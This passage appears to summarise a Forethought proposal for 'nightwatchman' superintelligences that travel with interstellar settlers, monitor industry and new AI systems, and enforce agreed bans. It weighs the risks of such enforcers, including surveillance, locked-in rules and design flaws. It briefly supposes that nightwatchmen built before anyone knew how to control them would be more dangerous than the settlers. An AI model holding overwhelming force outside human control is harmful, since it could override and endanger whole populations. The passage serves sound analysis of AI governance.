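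The nightwatchman would have to be more powerful than anything else in its settlement. It would monitor heavy industry and new AI systems, stop prohibited projects, and let probes leave only if they carried a copy of it. It could receive new rules by radio, for instance after a vote or the discovery of a new danger, and might also enforce contracts between distant settlements. Otherwise the inhabitants would govern themselves. This is the most complete proposal yet for closing the escape route, because the enforcer would always arrive with the settlers.

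The nightwatchman would also have to arrive first. If people sent other probes before they had designed a reliable nightwatchman, it might never catch up with them, or might find a settlement strong enough to defeat it. Forethought therefore suggests that people may need to delay interstellar expansion while they choose the rules. Slow probes that could not copy themselves would be harmless and could leave earlier.

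The proposal depends on a superintelligence that people can trust with overwhelming force, but superintelligence is one of the technologies Deudney wants governments to restrain. If governments built such systems before knowing how to control them, the nightwatchmen would be more dangerous than the settlers.

Forethought itself worries that a bad set of rules could become permanent. It also worries that rules might stop moral progress if they were too broad or too hard to change, and would let dangerous people get around them if they were too narrow or too easy to change.

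If every nightwatchman had the same design, one mistake could put all the settlements at risk. Using several designs would limit the damage from any one mistake but make it more likely that at least one design was faulty. With a hundred independent designs, each with a 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw, the chance that at least one is flawed is about 63 per cent. Variety therefore makes sense when harms stay local, but it could be fatal if a single failure could destroy everything.

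Surveillance would probably have to cover every large industrial site, which some people would consider incompatible with freedom or privacy. Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe had carried galaxies too far apart to affect one another, although this would leave nobody to prevent suffering within each galaxy. Forethought would not trust any present government with such powers. It hopes that engineers will eventually be able to prove that a system enforces only the few agreed bans, and would probably oppose the idea if they could not.
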